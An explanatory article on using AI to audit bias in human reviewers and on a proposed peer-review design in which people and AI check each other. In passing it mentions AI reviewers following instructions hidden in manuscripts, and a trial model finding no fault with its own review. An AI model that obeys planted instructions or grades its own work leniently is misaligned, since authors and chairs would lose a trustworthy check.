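# Using AI to reveal bias in human reviewers, and the risks when people and AI check each other

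## What it means for people and AI to check each other

Many decisions rest on one person's judgement. A referee scores a scientific paper, a teacher grades an essay, a radiologist reads a scan, and a paid rater picks the better of two chatbot answers. People in these roles make errors they do not notice, and AI tools can point out some of them. AI tools also make errors, and institutions ask people to look for them. Mutual checking means that AI examines human judgements and people examine AI outputs.

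One rejected conference paper shows how hard the result can be to interpret. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, examined a submission that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had rejected from its 2025 meeting. Its four referees had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8, where 3 means reject and 6 means just above the acceptance threshold. The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.1 the written reviews without the scores and asked which score each text best supported. For the review scored 3, the model's answer was 6, and it flagged that review as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. An experienced area chair (the person who weighs the referees' reports and recommends a decision) then considered the material and recommended rejection, which matched the conference's decision.

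The referee may not have been unfair, because the text of the review may be more misleading than the score. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (Wen, 2026) examined more than 30,000 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2025 and found that reviews of rejected papers still contained more positive than negative words, which Wen attributes to politeness. If so, the referee meant the 3 and softened the text. Wen also found that a simple rule, "accept if the average score is above 5.8", matched the conference's decision about 91% of the time, while the best model that read only the text reached 81%. However, the chairs who made those decisions could see the scores, so the match suggests that they followed the scores but doesn't establish whether the scores were right.

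The scores may also differ because the referees' recorded scores date from after the authors replied to them, and the model did not see those replies. Wang and colleagues treated neither the referee's score nor the model's as correct. A chair can settle part of such a dispute by reading the paper, for example by checking whether an experiment is missing as a referee claims. But reading the paper won't settle how heavily a real weakness should count.

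### Bias, noise and ground truth

A reviewer is anyone whose judgement of a piece of work counts towards a decision, including referees, graders, clinicians and raters of AI outputs. Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the judgements being tested. A biopsy can provide it for a scan, and an answer key can provide it for an arithmetic exam. Peer review mostly lacks ground truth. Wang and colleagues sorted ten criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines and judged that only one, completeness of reporting, can be checked fairly reliably at the time of the decision. For five others, including technical soundness and reproducibility, the evidence is partial. They found no ground truth for novelty, significance, fit with the venue or clarity.

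Bias is error that leans the same way across cases. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgements that should be the same. Suppose three graders mark four essays whose correct marks are known:

| Essay | Correct mark | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 46 | 58 | 43 |
| 2 | 60 | 54 | 54 | 57 |
| 3 | 68 | 62 | 74 | 59 |
| 4 | 76 | 70 | 70 | 73 |

Grader A is 6 marks low every time, which is pure bias. Grader B is also 6 marks out every time, but the errors go up and down and average zero, so B has noise and no bias. Grader C has some of each: an average error of −6, with a scatter of 3 around it. If bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average, then

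average squared error = bias² + noise²

which gives 36 + 0 for A, 0 + 36 for B and 36 + 9 = 45 for C.

A and B are equally inaccurate but need different remedies. Averaging the marks of four graders like B, whose errors are unrelated, reduces the expected squared error from 36 to 9, while averaging four graders like A leaves it at 36. Noise is also easier to find than bias, because it shows whenever two people mark the same essay. A would give the same marks if asked to grade the essays again, so without the correct marks for comparison, A looks like the most dependable of the three graders. A bias may also affect only some cases, as when a grader takes six marks off the essays of one group of pupils and none off the rest.

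Scientific refereeing has both bias and noise. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at the 2014 NeurIPS conference that attributed half of the variance in referees' scores to subjective opinion. It also cites evidence that referees who can see authors' names show biases related to institutional prestige and gender, and that novice referees mark down resubmitted papers. Whether an error counts as bias or noise depends partly on whether one considers a single referee or the whole conference. A stern referee is biased, but across thousands of referees, some stern and some lenient, the differences act much like noise because luck decides which kind a paper gets.

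### The bias blind spot

A blind spot is a kind of error that a checker regularly makes or misses without noticing. People tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which is called the bias blind spot. This tendency hinders the simplest remedy, which would be to tell reviewers about their likely biases and ask them to watch for these.

The psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues first measured the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others, in 2002. In those studies, as described in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006), students read short accounts of several biases and rated themselves less prone to each than the average American and their own classmates. Travellers at an airport also rated themselves less prone than the other people there. Doctors thought that gifts from drug-company representatives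 swayed other doctors but not them. According to *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* (2023), the pattern begins in childhood and appears across cultures, as well as in hiring, law and investing.

Pronin's main explanation is that people judge themselves by their intentions and others by their behaviour. A referee who wonders whether they were unfair to a paper searches for an unfair motive, finds none, and concludes that the score was fair. But bias mostly works outside awareness, so a biased referee would probably find no unfair motive either, and good intentions are not evidence of an unbiased score. An onlooker cannot see the referee's motives and looks instead at the record, such as ten low scores for papers from a rival school.

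*How We See Ourselves and How We See Others* (Pronin, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants considered a man and a woman for the job of police chief, and then said whether street experience or formal education mattered more. They favoured whichever background the man had. They noticed no gender bias in their judgements, and the more objective they believed they had been, the more bias they showed.

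People who acknowledge that their way of judging is biased still tend to regard the resulting judgements as objective. In *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*, Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues (2014) found this among participants who rated paintings. Pacific Standard's *What, Me Biased?* reports that there were 80 paintings and that half of the participants were told to note the artist's name. In *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005) similarly found that people admit to bias in the abstract more readily than in any specific instance. A referee may well agree that referees are biased, and even that he sometimes is, without doubting his current review.

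The bias blind spot is better established than its explanation. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested 18 biases on 1,057 people and found a blind spot for every one. In their first experiment, participants rated the average respondent's susceptibility at 4.73 on a seven-point scale and their own at 4.20, and 58% thought an objective measure would confirm their self-ratings. Brighter participants had slightly larger blind spots, and the researchers found little evidence that this was because they were actually less biased. This counts against the hope that expertise will solve the problem.

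Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, found that people give more weight to introspection than to behaviour when they assess themselves, but not when they assess others. Mandel and colleagues found only a weak version of this effect, which explained about 1% of the variation in blind spots. They prefer a more mundane explanation. Respondents read that a bias is common before they are asked about the average person, so they may simply repeat what they have just read. If so, part of the blind spot in surveys is an artefact of the question. That would not explain the police-chief experiment, where the bias appeared in people's choices.

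Pronin's review of the evidence found that warnings alone have had limited success. Teaching people that introspection fails to detect bias removed the gap between their ratings of themselves and of others, but whether they then corrected their judgements was still an open question. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Psychology* reports that Pronin prefers to keep the biasing information away from the judge, as orchestras do when musicians audition behind a screen. A conference can likewise hide an author's name from referees, but they still have to see the paper's method and conclusions, and they may have strong feelings about both.

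### Two directions of checking

If reviewers cannot see their own bias, someone or something else has to look for it. Traditionally this has been a second person, and panels of referees work partly on that principle. But people who believe they see a matter as it is tend to take disagreement as a sign that the other side is biased, and Pronin reports that they see more bias the further apart the two views are. A reviewer can therefore easily dismiss a colleague's objection as partisan. A second review also takes up a scarce expert's time.

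In the first direction of mutual checking, software examines a judgement that a person has already made (a score with written reasons, or a term's worth of grades). It looks for signs of error, such as a score that the reasons do not support, a claim contradicted by the document being judged, or a bias that appears only across many cases. It flags what it finds, and a person decides what to do. In the second direction, the AI system produces the judgement (a critique of a paper, a reading of a scan, or an answer to a question), and a person accepts, corrects or rejects it.

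The argument for having people and AI check each other is that each might be able to detect the other's weaknesses. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) list both sets of weaknesses in *Position*, an earlier statement of their proposal for a peer-review system in which people and AI supervise each other. Referees have too many papers, sometimes too little expertise, and varying standards. Some put in minimal effort or have conflicts of interest. AI systems misread formulas and figures, invent citations, tend to score leniently, and can follow instructions that an author has hidden in the manuscript. These weaknesses seem to overlap little. A program can apply one standard to a thousand reviews in an afternoon, which no referee can do, and a specialist may know at once that a cited paper does not exist.

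### Two conditions

That argument holds only if the checkers make mistakes on different cases and whoever makes the decision acts on a correct flag. The degree to which checkers make mistakes on the same cases is called their error correlation.

A hypothetical example shows how the benefit of an AI tool depends on which errors it catches and how well the panel judges its flags. Suppose a panel makes 100 accept-or-reject judgements, of which 20 are wrong. The tool flags 16 of the 20, and the panel reverses half of those 16, leaving 12 mistakes. If the tool instead shares most of the panel's errors and flags only 4 of the 20, then 16 mistakes remain even if the panel follows every correct flag. False alarms can also add mistakes. If the first tool also flags 8 of the 80 sound judgements, and the panel reverses half of those, it makes 4 new mistakes, bringing the total from 12 to 16. So the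 panel has to be able to tell a good flag from a bad one, and in a field without ground truth that can be as hard as the original judgement.

Checking can also change whether two checkers err on different cases. In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) points out that an AI report can shift what referees investigate even if it arrives after they submit their reviews, as long as they know in advance which issues it will cover. A referee who expects software to check the statistics may skip them, and then nobody catches what the software misses. Gans suggests that journals randomly vary who receives the AI report and compare how much the referees disagree, which requires no knowledge of a manuscript's true quality. In the terms of the grading example, disagreement tracks noise, so if every referee picked up the same bias from the report, the drop in disagreement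 would look like an improvement.

Two common biases make it harder for people to act on the right flags. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, leads reviewers to dismiss correct flags on judgements that still feel right to them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it, leads people to follow false flags. When people check AI, automation bias also leads them to approve work they should have corrected.

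Checking an AI also gets harder as its work moves beyond what the checker could have done alone. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge unaided. Many rely on the idea that a criticism is easier to judge than to produce. Someone who could never have found the flaw in a long proof may still be able to follow an AI critic's objection to one line of it, but this helps only if they can tell a valid objection from one that just sounds plausible.

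## A peer-review design in which people and AI supervise each other

Submissions to computer-science conferences and journals are growing faster than the supply of referees. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions reports that the latest submission cycle of ACL, a conference on language technology, drew more than 17,000 papers, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. The time it took the journal TMLR to receive 500 submissions fell from about 60 days to 19. Overloaded referees make noisier judgements, so careless papers have a better chance of being accepted, which encourages people to submit more of them.

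In their February 2026 position paper, Wang and colleagues argue against several common responses to this. Banning AI leaves referees as overloaded and biased as before. Letting AI write the reviews introduces its misreadings and leniency. Paying referees or training them better does not remove their conflicts of interest. The researchers propose that AI and people each write reviews and that each side scores only the other's reviews.

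### The two phases

In phase 1, one fixed AI model reads the manuscript and writes a structured review of its strengths, weaknesses, correctness, novelty and clarity. The model gives no score, because a score could sway the people who read the review next. Several human supervisors, who need not be experts, then each score the paper. They justify the score by saying where they agree or disagree with the AI's review and what it left out. The supervisors may skim the paper but don't have to read it.

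In phase 2, human referees read the paper and write full reviews without scores. For each review, the AI infers the score that the text best supports, explains its reasoning, and flags faults in the review.

The phases run separately, without access to each other's output. The area chair receives everything and makes the recommendation. Wang and colleagues advise chairs to be highly confident when the phases agree, to give less weight to heavily flagged reviews, and to look closely where the phases differ. Authors reply to the referees as usual but need to answer only the AI comments that a human supervisor considers relevant. A referee who changes position dramatically after the reply has to explain why.

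The researchers estimate that the design could halve the work of reviewing. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers, and scoring an AI review takes half as much work as writing a full review. If a full review takes one unit of work, four full reviews per paper take 400 units. Under the new design, two supervisors per paper do 100 units of work in phase 1. If half the papers pass phase 1 and each gets two full reviews, that adds another 100 units, for a total of 200.

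Half of that saving depends on phase 1 screening papers out. If all 100 papers went on to phase 2, the total would be 300. So to halve the work, the conference has to reject 50 papers, each based on an AI review and two scores from people who may not have read the paper.

### Seven faults in a review

The AI looks for seven faults in each human review:

| Fault | What the reviewer does | Example |
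|---|---|---|
| Overly harsh | Rejects a paper over minor problems | Recommends rejection because of typos, though the results are valid |
| Overly gentle | Supports a paper without enough scrutiny | Calls the work promising despite errors in its method |
| Unconfident | Hedges and takes no clear position | Thinks the contribution might be useful but isn't sure |
| Superficial | Makes generic comments | Asks for better writing without naming a single unclear passage |
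| Inaccurate | Alleges an error or omission that isn't there | Says that an experiment is missing when the paper includes it |
| Subjective | Presents a personal preference as an assessment | Prefers another method and gives no reason |
| Misguided | Relies on irrelevant or misread material | Demands a comparison with a method meant for a different problem |

Inaccuracy is the easiest of these to verify, since anyone can check the manuscript for an experiment that a reviewer says is missing. Harshness and gentleness are much harder to verify, because someone has to know how severe the review should have been. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their October paper that conference committees rarely establish this. It is also debatable whether lack of confidence is a fault, since an unsure reviewer ought to say so.

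### The single-paper trial

The researchers tried the design on the rejected ICLR submission that referees had scored 3, 6, 6 and 8. The submission reported that people who spread a harmful request over several messages got past language models' safeguards far more often than automated single-message attacks did. The researchers picked it because the referees disagreed and a small change in the reviews could have reversed the decision.

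ChatGPT 5.1 wrote the phase 1 review, and four newly recruited supervisors scored the paper. Two were researchers in AI safety, one was a researcher in machine learning, and one was a doctoral student working on the security of language models. For phase 2, the study reused the four original reviews with the scores removed.

| Who wrote the reviews | Who gave the scores | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
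| ICLR referees | The same referees | 3, 6, 6, 8 | 5.75 |
| ChatGPT 5.1 (phase 1) | Recruited supervisors | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 |
| ICLR referees (phase 2) | ChatGPT 5.1 | 6, 8, 6, 8 | 7.00 |

Wang and colleagues pooled the eight new scores and reported an average of 6.125, up from 5.75 and above the 5.8 cut-off that Wen found to match most ICLR decisions. But the supervisors rated the paper just below the acceptance threshold, while the AI rated it well above. If the conference had used phase 1 to screen papers, this one might never have reached the referees. The area chair recommended rejecting the paper, and the conference had also rejected it.

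Politeness in the text and the authors' reply may explain some of the gap between the one referee's 3 and the AI's 6. A simpler reason is that the researchers also left out the separate grades that ICLR referees give for a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution when they gave ChatGPT the review. This referee had graded the contribution 1, meaning "poor", so the AI had to infer the score without the part of the review that best explained it.

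ChatGPT made three charges against this review. The charge of inaccuracy has some merit. The referee had written that the paper did not discuss defences against such attacks, and ChatGPT pointed to a discussion of how future defences might have to adapt. The charge that the review was misguided is weaker. ChatGPT criticised the referee for objecting that the paper tested only one base model and compared attacks with different budgets, but it had listed both points as weaknesses in its own phase 1 review.

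ChatGPT also flagged the other three human reviews, but it found only a minor inaccuracy in the one scored 8. As a side experiment, the researchers had it assess its own phase 1 review. It inferred a score of 8 and found no faults.

The area chair's reasons for rejection show how an unchecked claim can get through the design. The chair first objected that the paper was purely an experimental investigation, based on an unfair comparison, and proposed no new technique. This closely follows the wording of a supervisor who had not opened the paper and had concluded that it had no new technique because the AI's review named none. The chair also objected that one experiment lacked a clear measure of success. A referee had made the same complaint, and ChatGPT had flagged it as wrong and described the measure that the paper used. The chair received this flag but repeated the complaint without consulting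 the manuscript.

All four supervisors found their task easier than writing a full review. Three thought the procedure improved the quality of their work. The fourth, who had consulted the paper, thought it reduced the quality and worried that the AI's review was biased and lacked depth. The chair reported no clear difference in difficulty or quality.

One case can show that people can carry out the procedure from start to finish, and that certain things can happen, such as an AI supervisor finding a misstatement or contradicting its own review. It cannot show that the procedure leads to better decisions, because nobody knows whether this paper deserved acceptance. The unchanged rejection is weak evidence of reliability, since no second chair judged the paper from the ordinary reviews alone. Wang and colleagues call the trial a toy example and say it does not validate the AI's reviews.

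### From mutual supervision to limited authority

By October 2026 the researchers had moved the argument onto different ground. Wang and colleagues now start from the lack of ground truth for most review criteria, which they explain as follows:

| Ground truth | Criteria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | Completeness of reporting | Omissions are visible in the manuscript |
| Limited | Technical soundness, adequacy of methods, coverage of earlier literature, reproducibility, ethics | Referees can find some problems, but others need more time, expertise or data, or emerge only after publication |
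| None | Novelty, significance, fit with the venue, clarity | The answer depends on later events or on the reader's background and expectations |

The classification is rather coarse. Although novelty is in the bottom row, a referee can refute a claim of novelty by finding the same result in an earlier paper. The referee still cannot verify whether a real difference from earlier work is an important advance.

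According to the researchers, the lack of ground truth has three consequences. Referees apply the same criterion differently, and nobody can show whose reading is right. A chair cannot reliably tell a rival's tactical low score from an honest one. And no fixed rule turns comments into scores or scores into a decision. The researchers conclude that adding referees, training them or building better AI reviewers can bring only limited improvement, because there is no agreed standard for a good review.

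They therefore propose to limit what they call evaluative authority, the power of a judgement to shape the decision. The person who writes a critique should not be the only one to turn it into a recommendation, and someone independent should check any judgement that could affect the outcome before it carries weight. Others must be able to challenge the judgement and have it revised. If it sways a decision and later proves poorly supported, the record should show both the judgement and the correction.

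The independent check tests whether the facts support the claim, whether the reviewer interprets the submission correctly, and whether the problem is serious enough to justify the weight the reviewer gives it.

Ordinary peer review also allows for correction, through authors' replies and discussion among referees. The researchers object that these often come after a harsh review has already influenced the other people involved, so they want reviews to be scrutinized before that happens.

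Mutual supervision is now only "one possible instantiation" of these principles. People could do it without AI by giving each of four referees a human supervisor, though that would take more work than ordinary review. The version with AI no longer relies on screening papers out. Each paper gets two full human reviews and two human assessments of an AI review, which would take 300 units in the earlier example instead of 200. The October account of the trial omits the pooled average of 6.125. The seven faults are now a provisional checklist.

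This position is easier to defend because it doesn't require the AI to be a better judge than the referee. A chair can use an AI's objection as a reason to open the manuscript, whoever turns out to be right. A supervisor can then check facts and interpretations against the manuscript, but there is still no ground truth for how serious a weakness is, just as there was none for the original score. Much of the dispute over the 3 was about how much it mattered that the authors had used a single base model, which nobody denied. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't resolve how criteria should lead to a decision, and aim only to stop a single review from settling it.

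### Whether the AI is neutral

In February the researchers argued that fairness requires a "structurally neutral actor", safe from retaliation and from competing interests. An AI model partly fits this description, because it has no rival paper under review and no career that an angry author could damage. But it can still be biased without a motive to be unfair, and the trial showed two signs of bias. The AI's scores were higher on average than the referees', and it found no fault with its own review.

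Wang and colleagues reply that the leniency applies equally to all submissions, so organisers can correct it by changing the AI's instructions. An equal shift would do little harm because it would leave the ranking of papers unchanged. In the trial, however, the AI raised one of four scores by 3 points and another by 2, and left the other two alone. Subtracting a constant from every score would not remove this unevenness, though some of it may come from referees whose scores did not match their own text.

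Their other reply is that calling the AI lenient treats human scores as the standard, when referees may be too harsh. People tend to give more weight to negative information than to positive, and a referee may list flaws without asking whether the strengths outweigh them. This is a reasonable point, but the trial cannot show whether the referees or the AI came closer to the right score.

The October paper gives another reason to doubt the AI's neutrality. Developers train AI reviewers on past reviews, which contain the inconsistent standards and self-interested judgements that the reform is meant to curb. A model can apply such standards very consistently, like Grader A in the earlier example, who took six marks off every essay.

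### Whether the two phases are independent

The February paper describes the outputs of the two phases as "orthogonal signals", meaning that each gives the chair information the other does not. The phases exchange no messages, but the trial used the same model, ChatGPT, in both. If ChatGPT misunderstood the manuscript, the error could affect both its phase 1 review and its flags on the human reviews in phase 2.

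In phase 1, all the supervisors work from the same AI review. Their scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6 were much closer together than the referees' original scores. The researchers suspect that a long list of strengths and weaknesses made a middling score feel safest. Sharing one review weakens a safeguard in the February design, which relied on disagreement among supervisors to reveal a misleading AI review. If the supervisors all base their view of the paper on that review, they may well agree with each other. Wang and colleagues listed the shared review as a limitation in October for this reason.

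Letting supervisors skip the paper makes this worse. Someone who reads only the AI's review can notice that it is vague or contradicts itself, but cannot tell that it has missed an experiment. Two of the four supervisors opened the paper. In phase 2, the AI inferred its scores from the reviews alone and used the manuscript only to look for faults. So only two of the eight pooled scores came from someone who had consulted the paper to give a score. The total no longer included scores from the referees, whose job was to read the paper.

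In February the researchers kept the manuscript out of the scoring because a model that reads it becomes another reviewer and is no longer simply checking the human one. But they also cited evidence that models are poor at inferring scores from reviews alone, and by October they thought effective supervision might require both the review and the manuscript.

AI may also influence the human reviews. In 2026, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, assigns each reviewer a policy on language models that they must follow. According to Wang and colleagues, the more permissive policy lets reviewers use AI to understand a paper or polish their text, but not to generate the review. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a difficult proof could repeat the chatbot's error in a review that the chair regards as human.

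### Whether agreement justifies confidence

The trial could not test whether consistency between the phases justifies high confidence, because the phases disagreed. Even if both had averaged 7, the chair would have had to ask whether they had reached that score independently or the same model had influenced both, because agreement is weaker evidence the more errors the two sides share.

The researchers have since withdrawn the claim. In October, Wang and colleagues wrote that agreement gives a judgement some support without proving it correct, and that disagreement doesn't prove it wrong. When the two sides disagree, the chair compares them on the three questions and consults the manuscript if necessary. If the disagreement remains, the chair can ask for clarification, reduce the disputed judgement's weight by an amount the chair chooses, or prevent it from deciding the outcome by itself.

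The design also depends on people's willingness to use it. Wang and colleagues say it is an open problem whether referees will accept an AI that flags their reviews for bias. They ask for clear rules on how chairs use the flags and for safeguards against punishing referees because of them. The trial also suggests that when every human review gets a flag, the flag alone does little to help a chair decide which review to distrust. The researchers also warn that authors and referees may try to manipulate the AI.

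For these reasons they recommend starting with a pilot in which the AI checks human reviews and people make all the decisions. In February they wanted referees in the pilot to submit reviews without scores. The more modest October version has the AI check existing reviews, including whether the score fits the reasoning. They note that ICLR had already tried something similar in 2025, when it gave referees AI feedback on their reviews during a live conference.

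## How an AI tool can detect bias in a reviewer's judgements

The two-phase design examines one review at a time, so it misses bias that shows only across many judgements. If a teacher gives an essay 58, nobody can tell from that mark alone whether the pupil's name affected it. Callahan (2024), in *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?*, cites Carey Morewedge, a marketing professor at Boston University, as saying that a single hiring decision seldom proves bias, but many decisions together can reveal it.

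An AI tool can write pairs of nearly identical cases to test whether an irrelevant detail changes the reviewer's verdict. It can learn to predict the reviewer's decisions, which shows what those decisions depend on. It can also compare the reasons a reviewer gives with the score they give.

### Matched cases

In a matched-case test, the reviewer judges two versions of a case that differ only in a feature that should not matter, such as the name on an essay. The auditor supplies the cases and chooses the feature. The test measures how often the verdict changes and in which direction.

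The method is older than language models. *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, 2017) took it from a 2004 labour-market experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan and used it to test Airbnb hosts. The researchers created guest accounts that were identical except for the name and enquired about roughly 6,400 listings in five cities. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African-American names than guests with distinctively white ones.

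Each host responded to only one version of the request, so the experiment measured bias among hosts as a group and could not show whether a particular host was biased. The gap was widest among hosts who had never had an African-American guest, which suggests that only some hosts discriminated. A conference could test its referees in the same way, by sending them all the same paper but telling half that it came from a famous university and half that it came from an obscure one. But to learn whether one referee is biased, the auditor needs that referee to judge both versions of many papers.

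Suppose a reviewer judges 100 pairs of job applications. In each pair, the applicant appears to belong to group A in one version and group B in the other.

| | Accepted the B version | Rejected the B version |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the A version | 40 | 18 |
| Rejected the A version | 6 | 36 |

The reviewer gave different verdicts in 24 pairs, accepting only A in 18 and only B in 6. The reviewer accepted 58% of the A versions and 46% of the B versions, a net bias of 12 percentage points in favour of A.

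Some of these differences could be due to chance, because a reviewer who sees the same application twice doesn't always reach the same verdict. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 76 pairs with matching verdicts and asks whether the other 24 lean too far to one side. If the group made no difference, each of the 24 would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 12 to 12. The test statistic is

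(18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 144 / 24 = 6

which gives a p-value of about 0.014. This means that if group made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time. The formula is an approximation, and working out the coin tosses exactly gives 2.3%. The number of pairs matters a lot. With 50 pairs and a split of 9 to 3, the net bias would still be 12 points, but the statistic would be 3 and the p-value about 0.08, which most researchers would consider inconclusive.

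The 6 verdicts that favour B cancel out 6 of the 18 that favour A, leaving 12 pairs that account for the net bias and 12 that split evenly. The evenly split pairs may be noise, but the same pattern would appear if the reviewer favoured A for engineering jobs and B for nursing jobs, because the two biases would cancel out in the total. The auditor can test this by including some pairs in which both versions show the same group. If about 12% of those also get different verdicts, noise is enough to explain the even split. If hardly any do, the auditor should look at each type of job separately.

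Changing a name doesn't require AI, but language models are more useful when the feature being tested runs through the whole text, as dialect does, or when suitable cases are rare. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products. One, an engineer on an automated essay scorer, said that scoring African American students fairly required examples of high-scoring essays by them. These were very rare in the team's data, and the engineer wanted a way to find more without scoring every essay. Someone who audits a human grader needs the same rare cases. A language model can now produce them by changing the details that suggest who wrote an essay in essays that have already scored well.

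However, a model that changes an essay's dialect may also make the argument clearer or the prose duller, so the grader may be responding to quality rather than dialect. The auditor can reduce this problem by having the model rewrite both versions, so that neither is the original, and by asking people who don't know the purpose of the test whether the two are equally good.

Changing as little as possible between the two versions keeps their quality constant but makes the second easier to recognise. A reviewer who recognises it may repeat the first verdict, or may realise that it is a test and take extra care to be fair. Either response would hide a bias. Leaving several weeks between the two versions and mixing them in with ordinary work should help. Testing 100 pairs also requires 200 judgements, which is feasible for someone who rates chatbot answers all day but not for a referee who reads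 five papers a year.

### A model fitted to past decisions

If a reviewer has already made hundreds of decisions, an auditor can look for bias without asking for any new ones. The auditor gives a statistical model the details of each past case along with the reviewer's decision, and the model learns to predict the decision from the details. For a grader, the result might be:

predicted mark = 70 − 2 × (factual errors) + 5 × (clear structure) − 4 × (non-native speaker)

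Here "clear structure" and "non-native speaker" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The −4 means that, between essays with the same number of errors and equally clear structure, this grader gave non-native speakers 4 fewer marks on average. Random variation in the marks largely averages out over hundreds of essays, leaving mostly the systematic part of the grader's behaviour.

A language model trained on the full text of the essays may predict the marks better, but it has no simple list of weights to read. The auditor can instead run matched cases through it and compare the predicted marks. This combines the two techniques, and neither fatigue nor memory of the first version affects the predictions. But the model only predicts what the grader would do, and it could be wrong for essays unlike those the grader has marked.

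The −4 does not prove bias. The non-native speakers may also have made weaker arguments, and the 4 marks might be a fair penalty for that, since the auditor left argument quality out of the model. The −4 could also understate the bias. If the grader decided which essays had a clear structure, and was biased in doing so, then part of the bias is in the structure rating.

Amazon tested a hiring algorithm in 2015 and soon scrapped it. Callahan reports that it boosted résumés that seemed to come from men and downgraded those that seemed to come from women. Morewedge attributes this to biased hiring decisions by Amazon's managers, and Callahan notes that only 39% of the company's workforce were women that year. Morewedge may be right, but the make-up of a workforce also depends on who applies. To show that the managers were biased, one would need to know how they treated equally qualified men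 and women.

Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to, and often they don't. Holstein and colleagues report that school or district policies and federal privacy law typically prevent companies that work with American schoolchildren from collecting this information about individuals. A data scientist who worked on automated hiring told them that the team had built a tool to estimate people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, which the data scientist called "buggy", but had decided not to use it. Errors in such a tool would carry over into any audit that relied on it.

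A fitted model also depends on the circumstances in which the reviewer made the decisions. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms learn what people want by observing what they do, and get it wrong when psychological biases affect behaviour. This is a defect in a system that recommends films, but it is useful in an audit, which is meant to reveal what a reviewer did rather than what they intended. However, the behaviour may vary with the time available. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, summarises a laboratory experiment in which a model trained on rushed choices showed more bias against people outside the chooser's own group. So a model fitted to marks that a teacher gave late at night may overstate how biased the teacher is when rested. But if the teacher usually marks late at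 night, the model reflects the marking that pupils usually get.

### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

Even if the model is accurate, the reviewer may not believe it, because of the bias blind spot. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, tested whether people recognise their biases more easily in an algorithm trained on their decisions than in the decisions themselves. They ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants in total.

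Participants rated Airbnb listings or ride-hailing drivers, for instance on how likely they would be to rent the listing or how trustworthy the driver seemed. They saw relevant details, such as a star rating or a driver's number of trips, as well as irrelevant ones. The listings showed a host's name that suggested the host was Black or white, and the drivers' photographs revealed their age, gender and attractiveness. According to Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), participants gave their ratings twice, and the researchers trained the algorithm on the first round.

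The researchers then told participants about a bias that might have affected the ratings, such as a tendency among Airbnb guests to avoid hosts with distinctively African-American names. They showed each participant a set of ratings and asked how likely it was, on a scale from 1 to 7, that this bias had influenced them. In the first experiment, participants saw one of four things:

| Ratings shown | Whose ratings the participant thought they were | Purpose |
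|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | The participant's own | Baseline |
| The participant's own | An algorithm's | Tests whether the label alone makes a difference |
| The participant's own | Another person's | Tests whether a human label has the same effect |
| Those of an algorithm trained on the participant's ratings | An algorithm's | Tests whether the effect occurs without deception |

Participants saw more bias in ratings they believed came from an algorithm than in ratings they knew were their own, even when the ratings were the same and only the label differed. Because the ratings were identical, the difference cannot be explained by an algorithm exaggerating the bias in the data it learned from. A real algorithm might do this, and people would then be right to see more bias in its output.

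Distrust of algorithms doesn't seem to explain it either. Participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in those of an algorithm trained on the participants' own decisions. It also made no difference whether the algorithm had learned from their decisions or someone else's. How much bias they saw depended on whether they thought they were judging themselves.

In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge describes two further checks. The researchers offered participants a cash bonus if their assessment of the bias matched that of another participant who had seen the same decisions. This gave participants a reason to judge their ratings as an outsider would, but they still saw less bias in their own. The pattern also held among participants from the group the bias disadvantaged, such as women.

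These experiments also avoid the flaw that Mandel and colleagues suspected in surveys of the bias blind spot, because all participants learned about the bias and then assessed a specific set of ratings. Those most prone to the bias blind spot also showed the largest difference between themselves and the algorithm, which suggests the two effects are related.

It is less clear why people see their bias more easily in an algorithm. One explanation, from Pronin, is that people examine their own motives but judge others by results. People can't see an algorithm's reasoning any more than they can see another person's thoughts, so they have to look at its results. The other is that admitting to bias is unpleasant, and people find it easier to blame an algorithm.

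Celiktutan and colleagues found support for both. Participants thought race had influenced the algorithm more than it had influenced them, but they saw no such difference for relevant features such as customer reviews. Morewedge suggests this is because a preference for five-star rentals is nothing to be ashamed of. But Pronin's explanation predicts the same result, because people can remember thinking about the stars and probably can't remember thinking about race. So this finding doesn't help much in deciding between the two explanations.

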